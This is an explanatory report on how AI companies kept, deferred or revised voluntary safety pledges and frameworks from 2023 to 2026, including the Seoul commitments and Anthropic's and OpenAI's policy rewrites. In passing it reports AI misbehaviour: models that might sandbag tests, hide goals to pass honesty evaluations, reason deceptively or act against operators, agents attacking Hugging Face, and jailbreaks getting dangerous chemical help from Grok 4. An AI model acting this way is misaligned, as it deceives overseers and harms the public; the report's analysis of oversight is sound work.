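The same argument applies somewhat to bug bounties, since outsiders will not report flaws to a scheme they have never heard of, but it barely applies to insider-threat programmes, which no company promised to describe.

The pledge may not have covered every model in the study. Microsoft's flagship in the study was Phi-4, a small model. Microsoft could argue that its July promise did not oblige it to publish anything about Phi-4, because the model was not clearly more powerful overall than GPT-4. The study is therefore more useful as a measure of how far companies followed the spirit of the pledges than as a count of breaches.

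### The companies' own accounts

The anniversary reviews relied more on asking people. Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review contacted the seven original signers, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, Heikkilä found more progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research than on sharing information, reporting by outsiders and public reporting. This roughly matches Wang and colleagues' own scores, except that red-teaming looks better in the companies' answers to Heikkilä than in their published documents.

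Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked AI companies' safety work, told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta had bug bounties, but these excluded jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Stein-Perlman thought such a scheme "arguably complies", given how vague the promise was. He also said that OpenAI's bounty excluded problems with its models, whereas the later study credited OpenAI with including them. OpenAI may have changed its scheme in between, or its rules may have been interpreted differently.

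Government officials were more satisfied. Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, said in September 2024 that companies had "lived up to" their promise to publish a model card or transparency report with each major new system, Miller reported. Companies were publishing these documents, but they often left out the tests that matter most. All 16 companies described what their models could do, and 15 described uses they considered inappropriate. Only five published evaluations of severe risks, such as help with making weapons, and only five published results of adversarial testing.

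By the end of 2024, eight companies had published some account of how they were meeting the commitments, and Wang and colleagues disputed parts of these accounts. Meta said it had met the promise to share information by publishing material about its models. The researchers gave credit only for sharing that went beyond publication, because publication was a separate commitment. Salesforce cited its bug bounty without saying whether the scheme covered its AI systems.

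Meta also told Transformer that it did not test specifically for a model's ability to copy itself, a danger named in the pledge. A spokesperson said that Meta tested for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be considered a precursor. These are cases of reinterpretation, and Meta's are fairly mild, because publishing something is one way to share it and a model that cannot hack into a computer will probably struggle to copy itself onto one.

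### After January 2025

President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but the pledges remained in place. The companies had said they intended to keep them until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". It is unclear from the text whether a state or European law would count. A company could argue today that California's SB 53 has replaced part of its pledge, and a critic could answer that the parts SB 53 does not cover still stand.

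In 2023 the Biden administration said it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities". After it left office, reminders had to come from outside government. In March 2025 The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, noticed that Anthropic had removed the 2023 commitments from its website, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the company still intended to honour them. Removing the commitments from the website did not change them, but it made them harder for customers and journalists to find.

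### Did companies keep the cheap promises?

Companies appear to have complied unevenly, most likely because they kept the promises that matched what they already did or were easy to keep. The best evidence is the reporting commitment, which had several parts that a company could meet or miss in a single document. Every company published its model's capabilities, which helps to sell the model, but fewer than a third published evaluations of severe risks, which are expensive to run and can be embarrassing to release. All 16 had also joined a US government consortium on AI safety, which earned them the point for joining a forum. Only seven got the further point for belonging to a forum that shares sensitive information about risks.

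Cost does not explain every low score. No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI, which is cheap by the industry's standards. OpenAI's zero reflects a strict marking rule more than a broken promise. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a $2 million fund for AI education, but Wang and colleagues refused OpenAI the point because the fund's description mentioned AI's capabilities and left out its nature, limitations and impact.

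A few companies also took new and demanding steps. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, access to new models before and after release. The institute did not exist when they signed the pledges, so they could not already have been doing this. The pledges may have encouraged the agreements, but so may the executive order or a wish to shape future rules. The researchers found no similar arrangement at the other 14 companies, which had made the same commitment to share information.

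Deferral is almost impossible to identify under the White House pledges because, unlike the Seoul pledge, they set no deadline. A company that had published no safety evaluations by December 2024 might have been putting them off or might never have meant to publish them.

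## The Seoul pledge to publish safety frameworks, 2024 to 2025

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The pledge had a deadline, unlike the White House pledges, but still carried no penalty.

The sixteen included the first seven companies to sign at the White House, along with newcomers from France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined later. The UK government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that officials added the latest names on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline.

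### What a framework had to contain

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text of the pledge. Each company had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced. One threshold might be a model's ability to guide a beginner through making a biological weapon. The company also had to explain how it chose its thresholds, how it would keep risks below them, and what it would do if a model reached one.

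Companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold. The White House pledges did not require a company to hold back a model.

Companies also had to give staff clear responsibilities and enough resources, tell the public how they were carrying out the framework, and explain "how, if at all" outsiders helped assess their models. They could withhold sensitive details, and they could change their approach if they published their reasons.

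The pledge let each company choose its own thresholds and applied only to "frontier" models, defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A company with weaker models could argue that it had none that required a framework, although it would then be hard to explain why it signed.

### Who published, and when

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks a month after the deadline. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, came up with the idea of these frameworks in 2023. Its running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still had the same twelve companies after August 2025.

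| First published | Companies |
|---|---|
| Before the pledge | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google DeepMind (May 2024) |
| Later in 2024 | Magic, Naver |
| February 2025, the month of the deadline | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, xAI (draft only; final version 20 August 2025) |
| By March 2025 | Nvidia |
| Related document, but no framework for severe risks | IBM, Samsung |
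| No framework on METR's list | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Thirteen of the original sixteen signatories had no framework when they signed. Of those, only Naver published one in 2024. Six more published theirs in the month of the deadline, and the other six never produced a framework that METR counts. The file name of Amazon's framework includes "final-2-9", which suggests staff were still editing it on 9 February, the day before the summit.

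This looks like deferral, though some of these companies may have needed the time. Working out which capabilities would be too dangerous, and how to test for them, is harder than writing a privacy notice. But companies had three published frameworks to work from, and in August 2024 METR described what those three had in common. The summit gave companies an audience of ministers and journalists, so some may have finished their frameworks earlier and waited to announce them there.

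IBM and Samsung reinterpreted the pledge. According to METR, IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones. Neither company was building models near the frontier, so each could say that a lighter document was enough.

Sources disagree on whether Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has published a framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) reports that it has and is still putting the framework into practice. METR lists Zhipu among the companies that have not published one. The institute based some of its other ratings on companies' answers to a survey, which may explain the difference.

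### xAI's three-month promise

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of Grok, met the deadline with a draft. In it, xAI (2025) wrote that the framework would apply to "future models not currently in development". That excluded Grok 3, which the company released a week later. xAI also promised an updated version "within three months", and xAI repeated the promise when it reissued the draft on 20 February.

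xAI's own deadline for the final framework was 10 May, three months after the first draft. Wiggers (2025), in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*, reported for TechCrunch on 13 May that xAI had missed it, as The Midas Project had noticed. In July xAI released Grok 4 without a system card (Fortune, 2025). It published the final framework and a model card for Grok 4 on 20 August, more than six months after the Seoul deadline and three months after its own.

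xAI's final version was weaker than its draft in several places. The draft committed xAI to having outside experts test its safeguards and to telling law enforcement immediately about an imminent threat. In the final version, xAI (2025) wrote only that it "may notify" law enforcement and may give outside testers unredacted copies of its publications.

xAI also removed the draft's thresholds for dangerous capabilities. By then, Grok 4 had scored above the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests. The draft was unclear about whether those thresholds applied to a model before or after safeguards, so passing them may not have broken any rule. Even so, xAI dropped a limit soon after its newest model had exceeded it.

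One of the limits xAI kept is lenient. The company will deploy a model only if it is dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that MASK counts evasive answers separately from lies. Grok 2 lied 63% of the time, was honest 14% of the time and was evasive the rest of the time. A model that lied 49% of the time and evaded every other question would pass without giving one honest answer. AI Lab Watch also argues that a model with hidden goals could behave honestly during the test.

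The Future of Life Institute nevertheless put xAI in the top category for carrying out its framework, based on xAI's own survey answers. That rating could be accurate, because a framework is easy to carry out when it consists largely of things the company "may" do. xAI (2026) has since issued a new framework, effective from 30 June 2026.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

Companies that signed the Seoul pledge agreed to set risk thresholds and to stop development or deployment if they could not keep a risk below them. METR found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in eight and conditions for halting development in seven. Only six had all three: those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

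The Midas Project (2025) also found that six of the original sixteen companies had publicly met every part of the pledge. METR's six included Meta, which the Midas Project listed among the companies that fell short. Careful readers could disagree about whether a company had met the pledge, which is a weakness of the pledge's wording as much as of the frameworks. The Midas Project gave its highest grade, a B-minus, to Anthropic and gave six companies an F.

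A more detailed study came from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. On each criterion, a company could score from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, and it earned more for saying it "will" do something than for saying it "may".

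Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42 scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, the median, and xAI and Nvidia each scored 16%. Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%) scored lowest.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a hypothetical company matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

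A company can publish a framework that commits it to very little, as the scores for safeguards on released models show. The criterion is whether the company has set a measurable standard that its safeguards must meet. For example, a company could promise that fewer than 1% of attempts to trick its model into giving dangerous help will succeed. No company scored above 10% on this criterion. Anthropic's framework required that attackers be "highly unlikely" to get such help consistently, and Meta's required safeguards to reduce risk to "moderate levels", which it did not define.

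If testers got past a model's safeguards in 5% of attempts, Anthropic and a critic could disagree about whether this met the company's standard, and the framework gives no way to decide who is right. The framework therefore falls short of the Seoul pledge as well as SaferAI's criteria, because under a note to the pledge it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

xAI deserved a little more credit on this criterion than it got. Its framework requires models to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry, which is a number that someone could check. But xAI did not specify whether the limit applies when users try to get around the safeguards, as AI Lab Watch noted, and a model can refuse a plain question while answering a disguised one.

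Stelling and colleagues offer a fair defence of the low scores. Managing the risks of advanced AI is a new field, and they measured it against industries that have had decades to learn from accidents. They call their benchmark "aspirational", and nobody yet has reliable methods for meeting some of its criteria, such as estimating the probability that a model will help cause a catastrophe.

That defence works better for some criteria than for others. Even the imagined company would score only 39% on analysing risk, which suggests that the methods are missing. On governance, the imagined company would score 75%, while the median company scored 20%. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers and internal auditors, and an AI company could appoint them without new science. Yet eight of the twelve frameworks scored zero for an executive risk officer, and seven scored zero for internal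 audit.

The scores also reflect what companies published, not everything they did, as do Wang and colleagues' scores for the White House pledges. Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study, led the work that produced the criteria, and SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which ranked third. The study discloses this and publishes the reasoning behind all 780 scores. The 54% figure may also overstate what a leading developer could easily promise. Companies outside the five leading developers had the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria, and they may find ambitious promises easier to make because they are less likely to have to act on them.

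### Models released without a safety report

The Seoul signatories also promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, on 25 March 2025 without a model card. On 9 April, Fortune's *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (2025) called this an apparent violation of the company's promises. Google said that the release was "experimental" and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. It published a short card in mid-April.

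In an open letter in August, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul pledge. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks.

Google can defend its timing under the text of the pledge, which requires companies to assess risks before they deploy a model but gives no date for publishing the results. If Google ran its tests before March, it delayed publishing the evidence but did not skip the work. Its use of the word "experimental" is harder to defend. The public could already use the model, and if the label justified a delay, a company could put off its report for as long as it kept the label.

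OpenAI used a different argument in April 2025, when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. The Seoul text covers only frontier models, so this narrow reading had some support in the wording, but OpenAI decided for itself which of its models the promise covered.

Grok 4 was a more serious case because xAI later judged that the model could give dangerous help with biology and chemistry. According to AI Lab Watch, Grok 4 had no meaningful safeguards when it launched in July. In August xAI published the model card and reported that it had added protections, but about a week later the model still answered a request for detailed instructions for making sarin, a nerve agent. It then stopped doing so. Stelling and colleagues cite the lack of a model card at launch as an example of a company failing to follow its own framework, since xAI had committed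 to sharing test results. xAI could reply that its draft did not cover models already in development in February, but the Seoul pledge contains no such exception.

Google later faced another complaint. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Google released an updated version of Gemini Deep Think, a model for difficult reasoning problems, and relied on the previous version's safety evaluation. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which suggested that the updated Deep Think had been running on a new model all along. Google said additional evaluations had confirmed that the model was safe to launch, but the public had no report on the new model during that week.

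### Access for government testers

At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024, before the Seoul summit, that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access.

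In Seoul, companies agreed to consider the results of outside evaluations, including those by their home governments, "as appropriate", and to explain how outsiders were involved. The text did not require them to give outside testers access, so a company that gave none could keep the second promise by disclosing that.

Government testers did get better access to models. In late 2024 the British and American institutes published results from their joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. But companies still decided when testers could see a model. Time magazine reported that Google shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the British institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, only after releasing it to the public. Tests at that stage can still find problems, but too late to affect the decision to launch.

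Companies also controlled what the public learned about the tests. The first version of xAI's model card for Grok 4 reported that the British institute had tested the model. The institute had found that Grok 4 without safeguards, much like other leading models, posed a plausible risk of helping a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon. A day or two later, according to AI Lab Watch, xAI removed every mention of the institute without announcing the change or updating the card's date. The reason is unknown, and the institute may have asked for the removal. None of the twelve frameworks would have prevented it. Stelling and colleagues scored every company zero on whether it promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

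### What the deadline changed

The dates suggest that the deadline got companies to publish. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve, and most of that increase came in the month of the Paris summit. Without the deadline, it is hard to explain why Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published within the same few weeks.

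The deadline was probably not the only reason the companies wrote frameworks. By November 2024, EU officials were circulating a draft of the Code of Practice, under which companies would write similar documents. A company that expected to need a framework for Europe lost little by publishing one in time for Paris.

Companies that never signed are a weak basis for judging the pledge's effect. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign and did not publish frameworks, but METR's list has no framework from the three Chinese companies that did sign either. Unless the Future of Life Institute is right about Zhipu, the pledge made no visible difference in China. Much of the pressure that the pledge lacked may have come from Western governments, customers and journalists, who had less influence over Chinese companies.

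The deadline had much less effect on the frameworks' content. The three companies that had frameworks before the pledge average 29% on SaferAI's scale, compared with 17.5% for the six original signatories that published in February 2025. Naver and Magic published months earlier than those six and scored even lower, so haste does not explain the gap. The three early companies were also among the largest developers of advanced models, and all had revised their frameworks before SaferAI scored them.

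After the summit, the companies had no further deadlines. METR's list records later updates from only four of the twelve: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. The other eight had left their first versions unchanged, although they could have adopted stronger promises from each other's published frameworks at any time.

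## How companies changed their own frameworks, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all revised their safety frameworks in 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its framework, the oldest in the industry, and removed its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models.

The companies recorded most of these changes themselves. OpenAI explained its revision in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), and Google DeepMind (2025) announced its own in a similar post. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a log of every version since 2023.

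| Company and date | Old commitment | New commitment | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Rate each model's power to persuade people | Deal with persuasion in other policies | Persuasion does not meet the criteria for severe harm |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No exception for what rivals do | May adjust safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | The risks from other developers can change |
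| Anthropic, March 2025 | Define the tests for the next safety level by the time models reach the current one | Reconsider all thresholds at each upgrade of safeguards | Dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Protect models from theft by all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state | Exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state | Few employees could steal a model, and jailbreaks are a likelier route to misuse |
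| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Explore how to handle models that start to reason deceptively | Add procedures for models that could greatly speed up AI research | Such models might act against their operators' wishes |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Do not train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Keep current safeguards, and delay stronger models only in certain competitive situations | One company's pause could leave less careful rivals in front |
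| Anthropic, July 2026 | Show unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance | Show them to at least 200 employees | The company is growing and some details are highly sensitive |

### OpenAI drops persuasion and adds a rival clause

In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk, one of which was persuasion. It would not release a model that still rated high after safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that recent models had already reached medium for persuasion, one level below high. OpenAI released its next major model, o3, a day after it removed persuasion from the framework. The timing is suspicious but proves little, because nothing public shows that o3 would have rated high.

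OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework because it wanted the framework to cover only harms that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instant or impossible to undo. It left persuasion to its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that society has to deal with much of the problem but thought OpenAI should still track it. OpenAI could have dropped the lower levels and kept the critical one, which described a model that could get almost anyone to act against their own interests and so sounds severe enough to include.

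The same revision let OpenAI "adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

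Some of these conditions would be easy to meet. Once a rival has released a dangerous model, a second one may add little to overall risk, and almost any safeguard protects more than none. The most useful condition is probably that OpenAI must admit the change, because outsiders would at least know that it had lowered its standards.

Other parts of the revision tightened or clarified the framework. OpenAI started research on new dangers, such as models that deliberately do badly in tests, and promised reports on how well its safeguards work. It cut the four risk levels to two, High and Critical. The framework now bars the release of a model at the High level until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. OpenAI's leaders decide what is sufficient, on the advice of an internal safety group. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the new text, argued that this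 rule "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI did not specify how sure it had to be.

### Anthropic's smaller revisions

Anthropic built its policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. ASL-3, for example, is for models that could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make a chemical or biological weapon.

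In an early revision in October 2024, Anthropic extended the time limit for a round of tests from three months to six, and disclosed that it had finished one round three days late. It said the shorter interval had led staff to test often at the expense of testing well. That reason is sensible and a three-day delay hardly matters, but Anthropic did respond to missing the limit by relaxing it.

Anthropic both tightened and loosened its framework in its March 2025 revision. It added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme, but withdrew its promise to define the tests for each safety level in advance.

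Anthropic's change in May 2025 is the clearest case of a company loosening a rule just before it applied. On 14 May Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security requirements so that they no longer included protecting models from "sophisticated" insiders, a group that included any employee who could request temporary access to the systems that process a model's weights. On 22 May it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards.

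Anthropic argued that the danger from biological weapons comes mainly from many people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak is more likely to cause this than theft of the model's weights. But an employee who leaked the weights could have the same effect. Anthropic published the change and its reasons before the release, though it called the change a "minor revision" to a footnote. The public record does not show whether the company could have met the older standard in time.

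### What became of the promise to pause

Anthropic wrote in its 2023 policy that its safety levels "implicitly" required it to pause training if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures. The company later removed this promise, as PC Gamer reported in *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, which quoted the 2023 line.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to pause training if a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security and Anthropic did not yet have that security. Training could resume once it did. Anthropic also had to withdraw any released model it could not make safe enough and delete any stored weights it could not protect. It expected temporary safeguards to make these steps rare.

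A footnote weakened the promise by allowing Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, traces this exception back to 2023, when it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024, six months before OpenAI added its own clause about rivals.

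In version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, Anthropic changed the starting point. It promised to keep its ASL-3 safeguards whatever its rivals did. For "highly capable" models, which could automate or greatly accelerate the work of large research teams, it promised to delay in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.
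- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

Anthropic does not promise to delay if several companies are in a close race and one of them is careless. A company would be most tempted to cut corners in this kind of race.

Version 3.0 loosened Anthropic's promises about future models but, as Williams and Freund point out, lowered no existing safeguard. Under the old policy, a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress would have needed security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves. Anthropic now only recommends that standard, for the whole industry.

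Anthropic announced the change and published its reasons the same day. In April 2026, after readers had found the text unclear, it added that it could still pause in other circumstances. The current version, from July, commits the company to "strongly consider" pausing if that would make its models safer.

In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but argued that developers should slow down. The pause shows that a company may do more than it has promised. By dropping the promise, though, Anthropic gained the freedom to end a pause whenever it likes without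 breaking its policy.

### A threshold that changed as models approached it

Version 3.0 also replaced a threshold that Anthropic's models were close to reaching. Under the old policy, once a model could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold. It said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like, and it removed the threshold two weeks later.

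Anthropic set the new threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. It had already used that test for the next threshold up, so in effect it dropped the lower threshold. It also dropped its promise to write an affirmative case.

Anthropic saved itself less work than the dates suggest. If it had crossed the lower threshold, it would have needed ASL-3 security, which it already had, and a written case, but it would not have had to stop. It had also just published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered part of the same question. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had been pushing for it for about a year, since well before Opus 4.6 existed.

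Anthropic then changed the new threshold twice. In April it specified that AI had to double the pace of overall progress, not just the productivity of researchers. In the current policy's example, developers in a normal year might use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Doubling that pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

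In July Anthropic excluded from the threshold the case in which AI tools only make up for a slowdown elsewhere. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its normal pace without the tools, but they kept it at normal. The tools would have doubled the pace, but Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold. It reasoned that the threshold should detect AI progress that keeps accelerating, not steady progress. This is a fair reading of the rule's purpose, but it makes the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic disclosed the change in its log, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on it.

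### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind tightened its framework in September 2025. It added procedures for models that could accelerate AI research to a destabilising degree, because people might misuse such a model and the model might also undermine its operators. It also added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework.

According to METR's list, Meta had not revised its framework. That is weak evidence of commitment, since a company can also leave a framework unchanged because it never expects to be constrained by it.

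### Learning or retreat?

Anthropic (2026) defended version 3.0 of its policy partly by arguing that its early thresholds were guesses. When it wrote the first version in 2023, language models were mostly chatbots, and it expected tests to show clearly when a model had become dangerous. By 2026 its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models were also available by the time such studies ended.

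Anthropic also argued that no company could meet some of the later requirements alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its later safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

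The argument for dropping the pause is that if one developer stops while others carry on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies will set the pace, and the developer that stopped will lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic accepts that this situation "has not yet arisen" but wants to prepare for it.

Williams and Freund add that a burdensome rule can distort a company's judgement. If crossing a threshold requires a pause, staff have a reason to conclude that the model has not crossed it. Williams and Freund found the rewrite worrying at first but came to prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept.

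Critics reply that a promise was never binding if a company can revise it when keeping it becomes a burden. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic wrote that the old policy was clearly presented as unconditional, so making it depend on rivals was a "massive" change. Karnofsky pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals did not follow. He accepted, though, that people had easily got the impression of a firm promise and that Anthropic was responsible.

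In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic was giving up on hard commitments. He still thought it was better to admit this openly than to break the commitments silently later or change the policy just before a release.

The two sides are partly arguing about different changes. Ambiguous tests are a good reason to use better tests, or to act earlier because nobody can be sure, but not to remove the consequence of failing a test. The case for dropping the pause therefore depends almost entirely on the argument about rivals. That argument may be right, but any developer can use it, including careless ones, and it always supports the choice that keeps the company in business. Williams and Freund think a company that accepts this argument should campaign harder for regulation, since only regulation would bind its rivals. They also worry that other developers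 will copy the weaker promises without copying Anthropic's new risk reports.

### OpenAI applies its rule to Astra

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was developing a model called Astra that was unusually good at hacking. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. If companies always rewrote a rule before a model reached it, we would expect OpenAI to have changed its framework that summer.

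On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It had come to that conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in one form of training for the company's latest models. OpenAI's largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. The company estimated that monitoring raised the cost of the computing it covered by about 20%.

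OpenAI therefore declared that a model might have reached its highest threshold, and accepted the real disadvantages of doing so. It had another reason to be careful, because its agents had attacked Hugging Face only weeks earlier, though Astra was not involved. It also had a lot of freedom in how to respond, because the April 2025 framework required safeguards during development at the Critical level but, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the company had not yet worked out what they should be. OpenAI adopted stricter safeguards first and promised in August to "evolve" the framework to include them.

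### When a framework becomes enforceable

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observed that most AI risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had started to turn parts of it into law. California's SB 53 makes a large developer's own framework enforceable, which gives companies a reason to promise less in it.

If a company promises to meet a particular security standard before it trains a certain kind of model, an audit can prove a breach. If it promises only a "strong argument" that thieves will not get the model, a regulator has to show that the argument was weak, so a cautious lawyer would prefer the second promise. Wording can already matter a great deal, as in the dispute over whether OpenAI broke its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex.

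After California passed SB 53 in September 2025, both Anthropic and OpenAI separated their legal duties from their voluntary policies. By February 2026, Anthropic had a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. It now describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary and leaves legal definitions of catastrophic risk to other documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a similar document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit Californian law and the EU's Code of Practice. The document notes that OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and go beyond what the law requires.

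If the law applies only to the compliance document, a company can make ambitious promises in its voluntary one without fear of a fine. But regulators may then be unable to enforce the most ambitious promises, and a company could move a promise from one document to the other when the promise became inconvenient.

Companies were using vague language in their frameworks before California passed SB 53, so the law cannot be the main cause of it. OpenAI adopted the phrase "sufficiently minimized" in April 2025, and in August xAI filled its framework with things it "may" do. Karnofsky had also begun pushing for Anthropic's rewrite months before the law passed.

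Anthropic's publications since then still fit the incentive quite well. Its firmest promises are about procedure, such as publishing a risk report every three to six months, while its promises about how safe a model must be are much looser. It sets precise safety targets in a separate roadmap but states that these are not "hard commitments". One target was to build, by January 2027, a system for finding jailbreaks that matched or beat everyone in its bug bounty programmes. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this target in October 2026, almost three months early.

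Anthropic says it chose this mixture of firm procedures and non-binding targets because it had learned how hard it is to predict what safety will require. A company worried about lawsuits would also choose this mixture.

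## Europe's training-data summaries before and after enforcement day

Since 2 August 2025, AI companies have had to publish a summary of the training data for each new general-purpose model they put on the EU market. Five months later, researchers could find only five summaries, none from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The researchers had found 39 by 7 August 2026, five days after the Commission gained the power to fine companies, and 80 by early December.

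Training-data summaries are easier to judge than safety frameworks because the law sets the date each one is due and the Commission has published a form for companies to fill in. Companies set their own terms for safety frameworks, so it is hard to tell when one is late or incomplete.

### What companies have to publish

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train a model. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) explains that the summary should tell rightsholders, such as authors and publishers, and people whose personal data a company may have collected enough about the data to use their legal rights. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the Act's duties but not from this one.

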